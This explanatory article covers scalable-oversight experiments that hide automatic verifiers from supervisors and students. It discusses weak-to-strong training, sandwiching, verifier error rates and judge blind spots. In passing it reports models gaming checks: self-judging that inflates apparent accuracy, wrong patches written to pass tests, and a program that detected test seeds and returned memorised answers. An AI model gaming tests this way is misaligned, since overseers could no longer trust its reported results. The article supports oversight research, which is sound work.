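# Hiding an available automatic checker from supervisors and students in AI oversight experiments

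## Why would an experimenter hide a working verifier?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge. Developers mostly steer language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The people overseeing it could not say confidently whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run, so training on their ratings would reward code that looks right to them.

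Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise from that position. One is debate, where a model argues for and against an answer and a human judge decides. Another is to have a model write critiques that help the human rater. It is hard to test whether such a method works, because the test compares the supervisor's verdicts with the correct ones, and nobody has those when nobody can judge the work.

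In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train on those judgments. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had become nearly perfect. Zhou could measure the gap only because a separate program compared every final answer with a stored solution, and neither the judge nor the training process received the result. The gap was this wide partly because Zhou deliberately made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the models could reason step by step, and got 76% to 88% of the problems right to begin with, the gap was roughly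 0.1.

### Programs that check answers

An automatic verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct. Zhou's is an answer matcher, one of the simplest kinds. It compares the model's final answer with the one stored in the dataset for that problem. For harder problems, it tests whether the two answers are mathematically equivalent, so that 1/2 and 0.5 both pass. In both cases it ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

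For code, the usual verifier is a suite of unit tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct output. A program that fails only on untested inputs will pass. Zhou also did the comparison on code, withholding the unit tests from the judge. Even before any training against it, the judge's pass rate was about 28 percentage points above the true success rate of 30%.

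Writing an answer key or tests takes work up front but makes checking nearly effortless afterwards, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks can't be made easy to check this way. Wei gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for health benefits.

Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research, checks mathematical proofs. It relies on a correspondence between logic and computing. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, explains that a mathematical statement corresponds to a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows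 from the axioms. Lean needs no stored answer, and a lucky guess does not pass because the kernel checks the whole argument. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so people have to read the statement to judge that.

The same programs can train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, the verifier marks each attempt without human ratings, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that for this kind of practice, the model must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Mathematics and code meet those conditions, which Karpathy gives as the reason models have improved so quickly there, possibly beyond top experts, while creative and strategic work has lagged. Wei turns the same observation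 into a good rule of thumb, the "verifier's law", that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

### The puzzle

Suppose a researcher has a set of maths problems, an answer matcher, and a supervision method to test. A weak model grades a strong model's solutions, and the strong model trains on the grades. The matcher could grade the same solutions with almost no errors and very little compute, so anyone who wanted a better maths model would train on the matcher's verdicts instead. The method would therefore be useful only where nobody can score the experiment. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) concede this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, in an aside about their own verifier, which is not available to their training loop: "if it were, one would simply verify with it".

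The maths problems stand in for some other task that has no verifier, so the researcher doesn't want the maths model itself and uses the verifier only to measure results. Rajput and colleagues compare the arrangement to a wind tunnel. They have one model solve maths problems and ask a second model whether each solution is correct. The second model sees the problem and the worked solution but not the reference answer, so it has to judge from the argument, as it would on a task with no answer key. The verifier, in this case a matcher, then records where the second model's judgments were wrong. The researchers use its verdicts only in their measurements.

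The student is the model that produces the answers, and the supervisor is the person or model, usually weaker than the student, whose imperfect judgments are used to train the student or select among its answers. The ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer. A hidden verifier is an automatic verifier that the experimenter uses to supply the ground truth for scoring, without showing the supervisor or the student its verdicts on the items under study.

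The researcher has to keep the verifier's verdicts from both the supervisor and the student, because resolving to ignore them is not enough. A supervisor who could see them would stop making the mistakes the researcher wants to study. A student trained on even some of the verdicts might improve because of the verifier, and the researcher would wrongly credit the supervisor.

Rajput and colleagues expect two objections to their design, one of which is that they should just use the verifier. They do use it as a control. In one condition, the verifier itself acts as supervisor and accepts no wrong answers, which provides a baseline for the fallible supervisors. Zhou's study has a similar control. With the algorithm and the data unchanged, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the stored solution instead of answers that the judge approved. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's pass rate did not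 inflate. Since the training procedure was the same in both runs, this shows that the judge's rewards caused the inflation in the run that used them.

The other complaint is that mathematics is a poor substitute for tasks without clear criteria of success. Rajput and colleagues reply that they treat it as a model system. A supervisor without the answer key accepts wrong solutions that look convincing and rejects sound ones that look unusual, so its judgment is fallible in the way the experiment requires. This answers only part of the complaint, because it does not show whether a supervisor makes the same sort of errors, at a similar rate, when it reviews the quality of code or checks the claims in a long report. Rajput and colleagues say they did not test this. Hiding the verifier may also remove the generation-verification gap, which real oversight relies on. This gap is the gain in answer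 quality from having a judge filter a model's answers.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

Two experimental traditions work this way. The older one is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned into an experiment. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it however they like, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

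The experts here serve as the hidden verifier. They can judge the answers correctly, but participants don't see their judgments. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each of these questions, too little time to read the whole story. Participants who could consult an unreliable chat model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

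The study was small, with 100 questions per task and five participants on each. The researchers excluded one participant per task for performing too well. On QuALITY, that person scored 89% unaided, against 49% for the others, and also beat the model. The exclusion makes sense because a non-expert who can do the task alone provides no evidence about supervising work beyond one's own ability. But it means the researchers had to ensure that the supervisors were weak, by choosing the participants and limiting their time.

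The second tradition, weak-to-strong training, replaces the weak human with a weak model. Burns and colleagues fine-tune a strong model on labels from a much smaller model and ask how far the strong model outperforms the smaller one. The experiments run quickly because they need no human participants, and researchers can repeat them with any pair of models. Burns and colleagues note the resemblance to sandwiching and warn that a small model's errors may differ from the errors people would make.

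Their measure of success has become the standard one. It needs three scores on the same task. The first is the supervisor's own score, and the second is the score of the student after training on the supervisor's labels. The third is the strong ceiling, the score that the student reaches when it trains on ground truth instead. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

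Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the problems right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has covered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor, errors included, gets 0, and a student that matches one trained on the correct answers gets 1. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor. When the supervisor and ceiling are close together, small changes in the student's score change PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one extra point for the student raises PGR by 0.5.

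Calculating PGR requires ground truth both to score every model and to train the one that sets the ceiling. On a task with no verifier and no experts, a researcher could not calculate it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they allow themselves ground truth "for scientific and evaluation purposes" and note that it will not be available for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate.

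### Correct answers that few people could judge

For most of this history, experimenters had known answers only for problems that people could solve. Stored solutions to grade-school problems exist because people can solve them, and sandwiching stops working once the model overtakes the experts. This stopped being true in the autumn of 2026, at least in mathematics.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a good case. It held that the number of edges in the shortest path between any two corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon or cube, is bounded by a polynomial in the polytope's dimension and number of faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. The conjecture stayed open until November 24, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. Expert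 opinion could not have served as an answer key, because most researchers in the field would not have bet either way, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts, who works on optimization, accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it comes with a Lean certificate. Nobody could build the counterexample and measure it either, since the smallest one has dimension $10^{10^{19}}$, according to an AI model's estimate that Huiberts reports.

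Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to read. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. The article also addresses the worry about relying on one piece of software to check another. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

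Some mathematicians are uneasy about this. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this essentially an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go much further. They hold that a proof becomes knowledge only when people read, criticize and absorb it, and they describe OpenAI's October release of 722 dense manuscripts as industrial pollution. Their objection hardly affects the use of Lean as a hidden verifier, because an experimenter needs correct labels. Proofs that are hard to read are even an advantage here. The experimenter could give a supervisor the written proof, withhold Lean's verdict, and measure how well the supervisor judges an argument beyond its competence, without having to weaken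 the supervisor with a five-minute time limit.

One practical problem is that the checker's label may not apply to the text the supervisor reads. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with a Lean formalization, and a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A supervisor who found a real error in the paper would then lose marks for it, because the label is based on the code.

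The other problem is that testing a supervisor requires wrong proofs as well as correct ones, and wrong ones are in short supply. A proof without a Lean formalization is not necessarily wrong. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, marks which of the October results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields have a formalization, and many have none. OpenAI says in its notes only that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". An experimenter would probably have to create the wrong proofs, for instance by altering a step in a formalized proof until Lean rejects it and changing the written version to match. Such errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

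## Who may see the verifier's verdicts, and when?

Coding problems make a convenient example because wrong programs, unlike wrong proofs, are easy to obtain. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 coding problems, each with a suite of unit tests, and has several models each write a program for every problem. Each item pairs a problem with one program, and the task is to judge whether the program is correct. Running the tests gives the verifier's verdict. A small model acts as supervisor and a large one as student. The researcher wants to know how well the large model can judge programs if it learns only from the small model's judgments.

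### One dataset in four parts

The researcher divides the problems into four parts of 1,000. All programs for the same problem stay in the same part, because seeing the verdict on one gives a supervisor information about the others. Burns and colleagues likewise kept questions with a common premise together. Some overlap is easy to miss. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, drew training and test questions from the same trivia collection, and 324 of the 750 test questions were near-duplicates of a training question. For results that the duplicates might affect, they report figures with and without them.

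The first part is for training the supervisor, a small model. The supervisor gets the programs and the verifier's verdicts, and learns to judge correctly in, say, 60% of cases.

The supervisor gets no verdicts for the second part. It gives each program a probability of being correct, and the researcher trains the student using these probabilities as labels.

The third part, the development part, is for decisions made during the experiment, such as when to stop training. A student that trains for too long starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The verdicts would show the best moment to stop, but the researcher has to use the supervisor's labels, which show it less well. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping by ground truth instead of by the supervisor's labels raised PGR by 10 percentage points. They call this cheating, since nobody could do it on a task without a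 verifier.

On the final test part, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all judge programs they have not seen before, and the verifier scores their judgments. The ceiling model is a second copy of the large model, trained on the verifier's verdicts for the second part.

| | Supervisor training | Student training | Development | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Items and verdicts | Items; produces the labels | Items; produces the labels | Items |
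| Student | Nothing | Items and supervisor's labels | Items | Items |
| Method designer | Items and verdicts | Items and supervisor's labels | Items and supervisor's labels | Nothing until the method is final |
| Final scorer | Nothing | Items and verdicts, to train the ceiling model | Nothing | Items, verdicts and every model's answers |

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, used the same four parts when it repeated the work of Burns and colleagues with public models.

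The people who design the method usually also do the final scoring, so keeping the two roles' access to verdicts separate depends on self-restraint. Burns and colleagues say they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. Software can enforce some of the other boundaries. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write verifiers and compared them with official ones. They separated the code that runs the agents from the code that holds the official verdicts, and neither imports the other.

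### How much may the supervisor know?

The supervisor in the invented experiment has seen several thousand verdicts, one for each program in the first part. Only the verdicts on the items it labels are hidden from it. Burns and colleagues set up most of their experiments this way. They split each language dataset in half, trained the weak model on the correct labels for one half, and used its predictions on the other half to train the student. They had to train the weak model first because small models do badly on these tasks without training.

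The real-world counterpart is a reviewer who learned the job on old cases with known outcomes and now has to judge work that nobody can check. The experiment makes this job easier than it would be in practice, because both halves come from the same dataset and the new cases are no harder than the old ones. Burns and colleagues also describe easy-to-hard generalization, a variant in which reliable labels exist only for easy examples. That seems closer to the reviewer's position.

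Verdicts on separate examples can also pass on more than general skill. Yue and Vance trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", and varied who graded the answers. A verdict on a single answer had almost no effect on new questions, but verdicts with a pattern did. Among the 750 training questions were twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. When the researchers switched only the grader's verdicts on those twelve from accept to reject, the share of unseen former-state capitals that the model refused to give went from 5% to 90%. (It had not forgotten them. Under a strict judge that taught the same refusal, the model gave nearly all of them correctly once the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".)

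A supervisor that learns from verdicts might pick up a verifier's biases in the same way. If the test suites never include an empty input, the supervisor could learn that mishandling empty inputs is acceptable and teach that to the student. This is an extrapolation, since Yue and Vance looked at students, not supervisors.

Rajput and colleagues withhold all verdicts from their supervisor, an off-the-shelf model that works from a prompt. This imitates a company that asks a commercial model to grade work for which the company has no labelled examples. In the sandwiching experiment of Bowman and colleagues, the supervisor was a person without the answer key, like a layperson who must decide whether to believe a chatbot. Withholding verdicts or answers does not guarantee ignorance, because the problems may have appeared in any of these models' pretraining data.

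Some designs hide the verifier only partly. The judges in most of Yue and Vance's runs saw no answer key, but in one setting the researchers raised a judge's threshold until it accepted as many answers as the key did. The judge still did not know which answers were right, but its strictness came from the verifier, and someone without a verifier would not know where to set the threshold. In another condition the judge read the reference answer, so it was hidden only from the student.

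How much to withhold depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher comparing training methods only needs a supervisor that makes plausible mistakes, and can easily get one by training a small model on the verifier's verdicts. A researcher making claims about how far to trust human reviewers or commercial judges needs a supervisor that resembles them, and they will not have had thousands of verdicts on similar cases.

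### What Burns and colleagues found

The results are from 2023 and used models in the GPT-4 family, which are now far behind current models. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles that required finding the best move, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It isn't obvious why it should recover any of the gap, since the training rewards agreement with the supervisor, including its mistakes. The proposed explanation is that the large model already knows a good deal about the task from pretraining, and the labels mainly bring this knowledge out. Consistent with this, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller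 ones did.

They then changed the training objective so that the student could hold on to its own opinion. EleutherAI writes the simplest version of this confidence loss as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The first term moves the student's probability towards the supervisor's, and the second moves it towards the student's own rounded answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms have equal weight, so a student that is confident enough can keep its answer when it disagrees with a supervisor whose probability is close to 0.5.

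For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. In chess, plain training had a PGR of almost zero with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% when the two models were close in size. On reward modelling, its PGR was roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%, which is discouraging because developers use reward modelling to train chatbots.

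EleutherAI had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. On another four, every model was close to perfect. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant, and none of the group's other modifications helped reliably. Burns and colleagues had not seen much benefit from the confidence loss at this model size either, so the replication supports the basic effect but provides little evidence about the jump to 80%.

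### What if the verifier is wrong?

All of these percentages depend on the ceiling, which is the score that one training procedure achieves with one set of the verifier's verdicts. The ceiling has to come from the verifier because the question is how far the student gets beyond the supervisor's labels. It is not a hard limit, and errors in the verdicts affect it twice, once in training and once in scoring.

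Some errors do no harm to PGR. Suppose the tests give the wrong verdict on a fraction $e$ of the final test items, and suppose these errors are unrelated to which items a model gets right. A model with true accuracy $a$ then agrees with the tests on a share

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

of the items. The second term is there because a wrong model and a wrong verdict agree when only two labels are possible. PGR is a ratio of differences between such scores, so the added $e$ drops out and the factor $(1-2e)$ cancels. With true accuracies of 60%, 72% and 80% for supervisor, student and ceiling, and 10% wrong verdicts, the measured scores are 58%, 67.6% and 74%. PGR is 9.6/16, which is 0.6, just as it would be with perfect verdicts. The only cost is that the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16, so the estimate is noisier.

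A model can learn a verifier's errors when they follow a pattern. If the ceiling model has learned which faulty programs pass the tests, it might agree with the verdicts 80% of the time instead of 74%. PGR then falls to 9.6/22, or 0.44, and the student looks worse even though it hasn't changed. In Burns and colleagues' design, the supervisor also learns from verdicts, so its score may rise too, and the net effect could be a higher or lower PGR.

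#### How often official verifiers are wrong

Several audits in 2026 found high error rates in automatic checkers. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from GitHub. A model gets a code repository and a description of a problem, and its proposed change, called a patch, counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the developers' own fix. Because the developers wrote those tests for their own fix, a correct patch may fail for lacking a function name that the description doesn't mention. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this type, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). They found a test that rejects correct fixes in 55% of 2,001 tasks. On a set of tasks without that fault, at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. Language models did most of the judging, but an error counted only if it showed up when the code ran.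 Two of the researchers then checked 45 flagged tests without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed with the verdicts on 33, so the 55% may be somewhat too high.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others miss incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

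Verifiers for tasks other than coding also make mistakes. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues ran answers of known correctness through the official verifiers of six benchmarks. They confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, and in 57 of 146 in τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. On 23 of the τ²-bench tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. One evaluator for a survival analysis passed a solution with random numbers in place of the survival times. Two other benchmarks had far fewer confirmed defects, in 6 of 66 and 3 of 70 tasks. Most of the errors were too lenient rather than too strict.

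Even a simple answer matcher can go wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested math-verify, an open-source matcher, on 60 answers meant to count as wrong. It accepted ten, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on how strictly the final answer has to be marked. A stricter matcher rejected all 60 but could parse fewer answer formats.

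These rates do not translate directly into errors in a score. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, and the model succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With a stronger model and the same tests, the figure was 57.8%. An attack rate measures how many tasks a model can cheat on when it is trying to, whereas the error in a score depends on how often the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model produce wrong patches that pass.

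#### False rejections lower the ceiling

Yue and Vance give the clearest example of a damaged ceiling. The answer key for one of their datasets accepts few wordings and rejects 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit counts as right. They scored models by the audit, giving 100 for a right answer and 50 for "I don't know". Llama scored 61.1 before training. After training on the answer key, it said "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and scored 59.8. It scored up to 63.8 when trained instead on a fallible judge of about its own size, which had no answer key, and 65.2 when trained on a much stronger judge.

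A PGR calculated from these numbers would be meaningless. If we use the untrained model's score as the supervisor's, the student with the stronger judge gained 4.1 points, but the "ceiling" is 1.3 points below the untrained model's score, so PGR is about −3. Training on the key did improve the model on the other two datasets, where the key rejected only 4–13% of right answers. The audit needs some caution because the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also carried it out, although human annotators agreed with it on 93% of the items they checked.

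The effect in code is smaller but in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and, separately, on 512 tasks of equal difficulty that had passed their audit. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two outside benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce a similar gain. If cleaner verdicts raised the ceiling in the invented experiment from 80% to 82.4%, PGR would fall from 0.6 to 0.54, so leaving the bad tests in would make the supervision method look better than it is.

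#### False acceptances mostly inflate the scores

When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches, the trained model's scores on outside benchmarks did not change detectably. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined the same question more directly by training two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a larger set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the first copy's reward by 8.37 points, and roughly half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs. Yet the two copies' final scores on new tasks, measured with the larger set, differed by 0.20 points.

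So a leaky suite does much more harm when used for scoring than for training, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 training steps. Zhang also found that the wrongly accepted programs were present from the start of training and did not become more common. That resembles the harmless case above, in which the error is the same for everyone. But the supervisor and student are different models, and this experiment does not show that the suite accepts their wrong programs at the same rate.

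Larger models may also learn to exploit the tests. Rajan examined 873 test-passing solutions from the training data of an open coding agent, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One program recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table it had written. A ceiling model that learned from such data would score well for a reason unrelated to judging or writing programs.

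#### When the supervisor is right and the verifier is wrong

If a supervisor rejects a faulty program that the tests accept, the experiment counts this as the supervisor's mistake. As supervisors improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes are really the verifier's. One remedy is to use a better verifier for the final evaluation than for training the ceiling. Zhang did this with the larger test set, and Yue and Vance did it with their audit.

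In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks whose verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected at least some other answers. On two of the benchmarks, the verifier also had to give the same verdict three times in a row. When a verdict contradicted what the researchers expected, they decided by hand whether the answer or the verifier was at fault. This screening left 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks. It protects only against the kinds of wrong answer the researchers thought to construct, and a strong student may well come up with others.

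## What has hiding the verifier made it possible to measure?

An experimenter with a hidden verifier can count how many wrong answers a fallible supervisor accepts, which people who rely on the supervisor can't tell from its verdicts.

Rajput and colleagues did the counting for a cascade, an arrangement meant to save money. A cheap model (the student) answers every question, and a judge model (the supervisor) reads each answer. The user receives the answers that the judge accepts, and a more expensive model writes replacements for the rest. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the judges were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini. All of these models are well behind current ones. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

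### Counting the wrong answers that get through

Let $q$ be the student's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. The blind-spot rate, $\beta$, is the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts:

$$\beta = \Pr(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{answer is wrong})$$

The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is then $q\beta$.

The student with 7 billion parameters got 78 of the 200 hard MATH problems in this test wrong (39%), and gpt-4o-mini accepted about 33 of those wrong answers (42%). So about 16% of all the student's answers were wrong and would still have gone to the user.

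The stronger judges accepted far fewer wrong answers. $\beta$ was about 0.05 for gpt-4.1 and about 0.09 for gpt-5-mini, a difference too small to mean much with only 78 wrong answers. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Of the roughly 92 answers it rejected, about 74 were wrong and 18 were right, so it rejected about one in seven correct answers.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that a small blind spot cancels out the cascade's savings, because the expensive model now handles nearly half of the questions. This seems to slightly overstate gpt-4.1's effect on the cost. A perfect judge would also have sent 78 of the 200 questions to the expensive model, so most of the cost comes from the student's mistakes.

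Still, $\beta$ is not enough to describe a judge, because it doesn't count false rejections. A judge that rejected everything would have a $\beta$ of zero and be useless. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models that judged programs against a written requirement without running any tests. They often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse.

### Do stronger students make subtler mistakes?

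On the grade-school problems, Rajput and colleagues kept gpt-4o-mini as the judge and varied the student. The blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest student to 0.55 for the one with 14 billion parameters. The rates for the three largest students were too close to rank.

More wrong answers got through at the higher $\beta$, even though stronger students make fewer mistakes, which could have offset the increase. The number of wrong answers ranged from roughly 70 to 170 out of 300, depending on the student, so mistakes became at most about two and a half times rarer while $\beta$ more than quadrupled.

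Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes, which are harder for any given judge to catch. If so, oversight by a fixed judge gets less reliable as students improve. But errors in the answer matcher could produce the same pattern.

The matcher's errors can make the judge's measured blind spot, $\beta$, grow as students improve, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the matcher wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the truly wrong ones, whoever the student is. A weak student gives 500 right and 500 wrong answers. The matcher counts 525 as wrong, including 25 that are right. The judge accepts those 25 and 50 of the truly wrong ones, so the measured $\beta$ is 75/525, or 0.14. A strong student gives 950 right and 50 wrong answers. The matcher counts about 98 as wrong, and the judge accepts about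 53 of them, so the measured $\beta$ is 0.54, almost four times the weak student's.

It isn't clear how much of the real rise this explains. By the matcher's count, the student with 32 billion parameters still got more than a fifth of the grade-school problems wrong, which seems like a lot. The problem is less likely to affect the hard MATH results, because the matcher there tested for mathematical equivalence, and gpt-4.1 rejected about 95% of the answers that the matcher had marked wrong. If many of those had been correct, gpt-4.1 would presumably have accepted more. Running gpt-4.1 on the grade-school answers would be a cheap way to check how many correct ones the matcher marked wrong.

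### A steady 3% on the dashboard

A company that runs a cascade might also want to train the cheap model on the replacement answers, so that it needs the expensive model less often. Rajput and colleagues tried this over several rounds. In each round, the cheap model (the student) answered new problems, the judge rejected some of the answers, a stronger model corrected those, and the student trained on the corrections.

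Two measures tracked the error rate of the answers users would receive, including the replacements. The first was the share of delivered answers that the judge rejected on a second reading. A company could put this number on a dashboard, and it stayed near 3% throughout. The second, the error rate according to the hidden verifier, ranged from 14% to 32%. With an untrained student, it stayed near 13%.

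The judge's figure barely moved because it had already accepted most of the delivered answers, and it accepted them again. Any judge that gives consistent verdicts would produce this result, however bad its verdicts are.

Training made the student worse with every teacher that Rajput and colleagues tried, including one from the student's own model family. With enough rounds, the student's output format broke down and its measured error rate approached 100%. Some of the 32% could be correct answers, since a matcher may fail to recognize a correct answer in a broken format. The figures also come from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently. The gap between 3% and 13% for the untrained student is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the training.

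*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested a signal that a company could use to notice the problem without a verifier, and that takes little compute. The signal is how improbable a second model rates each word of an answer, on the theory that wrong answers will be rated more improbable. Gorbett and Jana compared it with answer keys that neither model had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers, the signal averaged 0.73 on the exam questions of MMLU, but only about 0.65 to 0.70 on grade-school maths for the pairs of models they highlight. That may be good enough for choosing which answers to check first, but it can't replace the check. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly scoring a small sample of answers against ground truth, which is sensible where ground truth is available.

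### The predicted error floor

Rajput and colleagues also have a theory of what would happen if the training did work. It divides the student's mistakes into those the judge catches, with mass $d = q(1-\beta)$, and those it misses, with mass $b = q\beta$. Only the mistakes that the judge catches lead to corrections. In each round, training removes a fraction $c$ of them. The student may also get better at problems it received no corrections for, so a fraction $\gamma$ of the improvement spills over to the missed mistakes:

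$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

After many rounds the caught mistakes are gone. The reductions in $d$ then add up to its starting value $d_0$, so the missed mistakes level off at

$$b_\infty = q_0\beta_0 - \gamma d_0$$

where $q_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the rates before training. If the formula gives a negative number, the missed mistakes disappear entirely. Otherwise, this is the error floor. Users keep receiving that share of wrong answers however long the training continues, and the judge never objects.

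On hard MATH problems, the floor depends heavily on $\gamma$. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, $q_0\beta_0$ is about 0.16 and $d_0$ is about 0.23. The floor is therefore 16% with no spillover ($\gamma = 0$) and about 5% at $\gamma = 0.5$, and it disappears from about $\gamma = 0.72$. Nobody knows the real value of $\gamma$, because measuring it requires a student that improves, and Rajput and colleagues never got one.

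In an artificial version of the experiment, a simple statistical classifier played the student and sorted points into ten classes. The judge had a built-in blind region where it accepted everything. At the start, the student was wrong 44% of the time and the judge missed 76% of the mistakes, so 33% of the delivered answers were wrong. With training, this rate fell and levelled off at 25%, while the judge's own figure for it was under 5%. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones, the rate levelled off at 30%.

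In the control condition, with the true verifier as judge, the student trained on every item, and the error rate of delivered answers necessarily fell to zero because a correct answer replaced every mistake. The student's own error rate ended at 30.4% in the judged version and 28.3% in a second control, where the true verifier picked out the wrong answers and the student trained only on those. The judge's misses therefore raised the student's own error rate by only about 2 percentage points. Most of the harm came from the judge passing wrong answers on to users.

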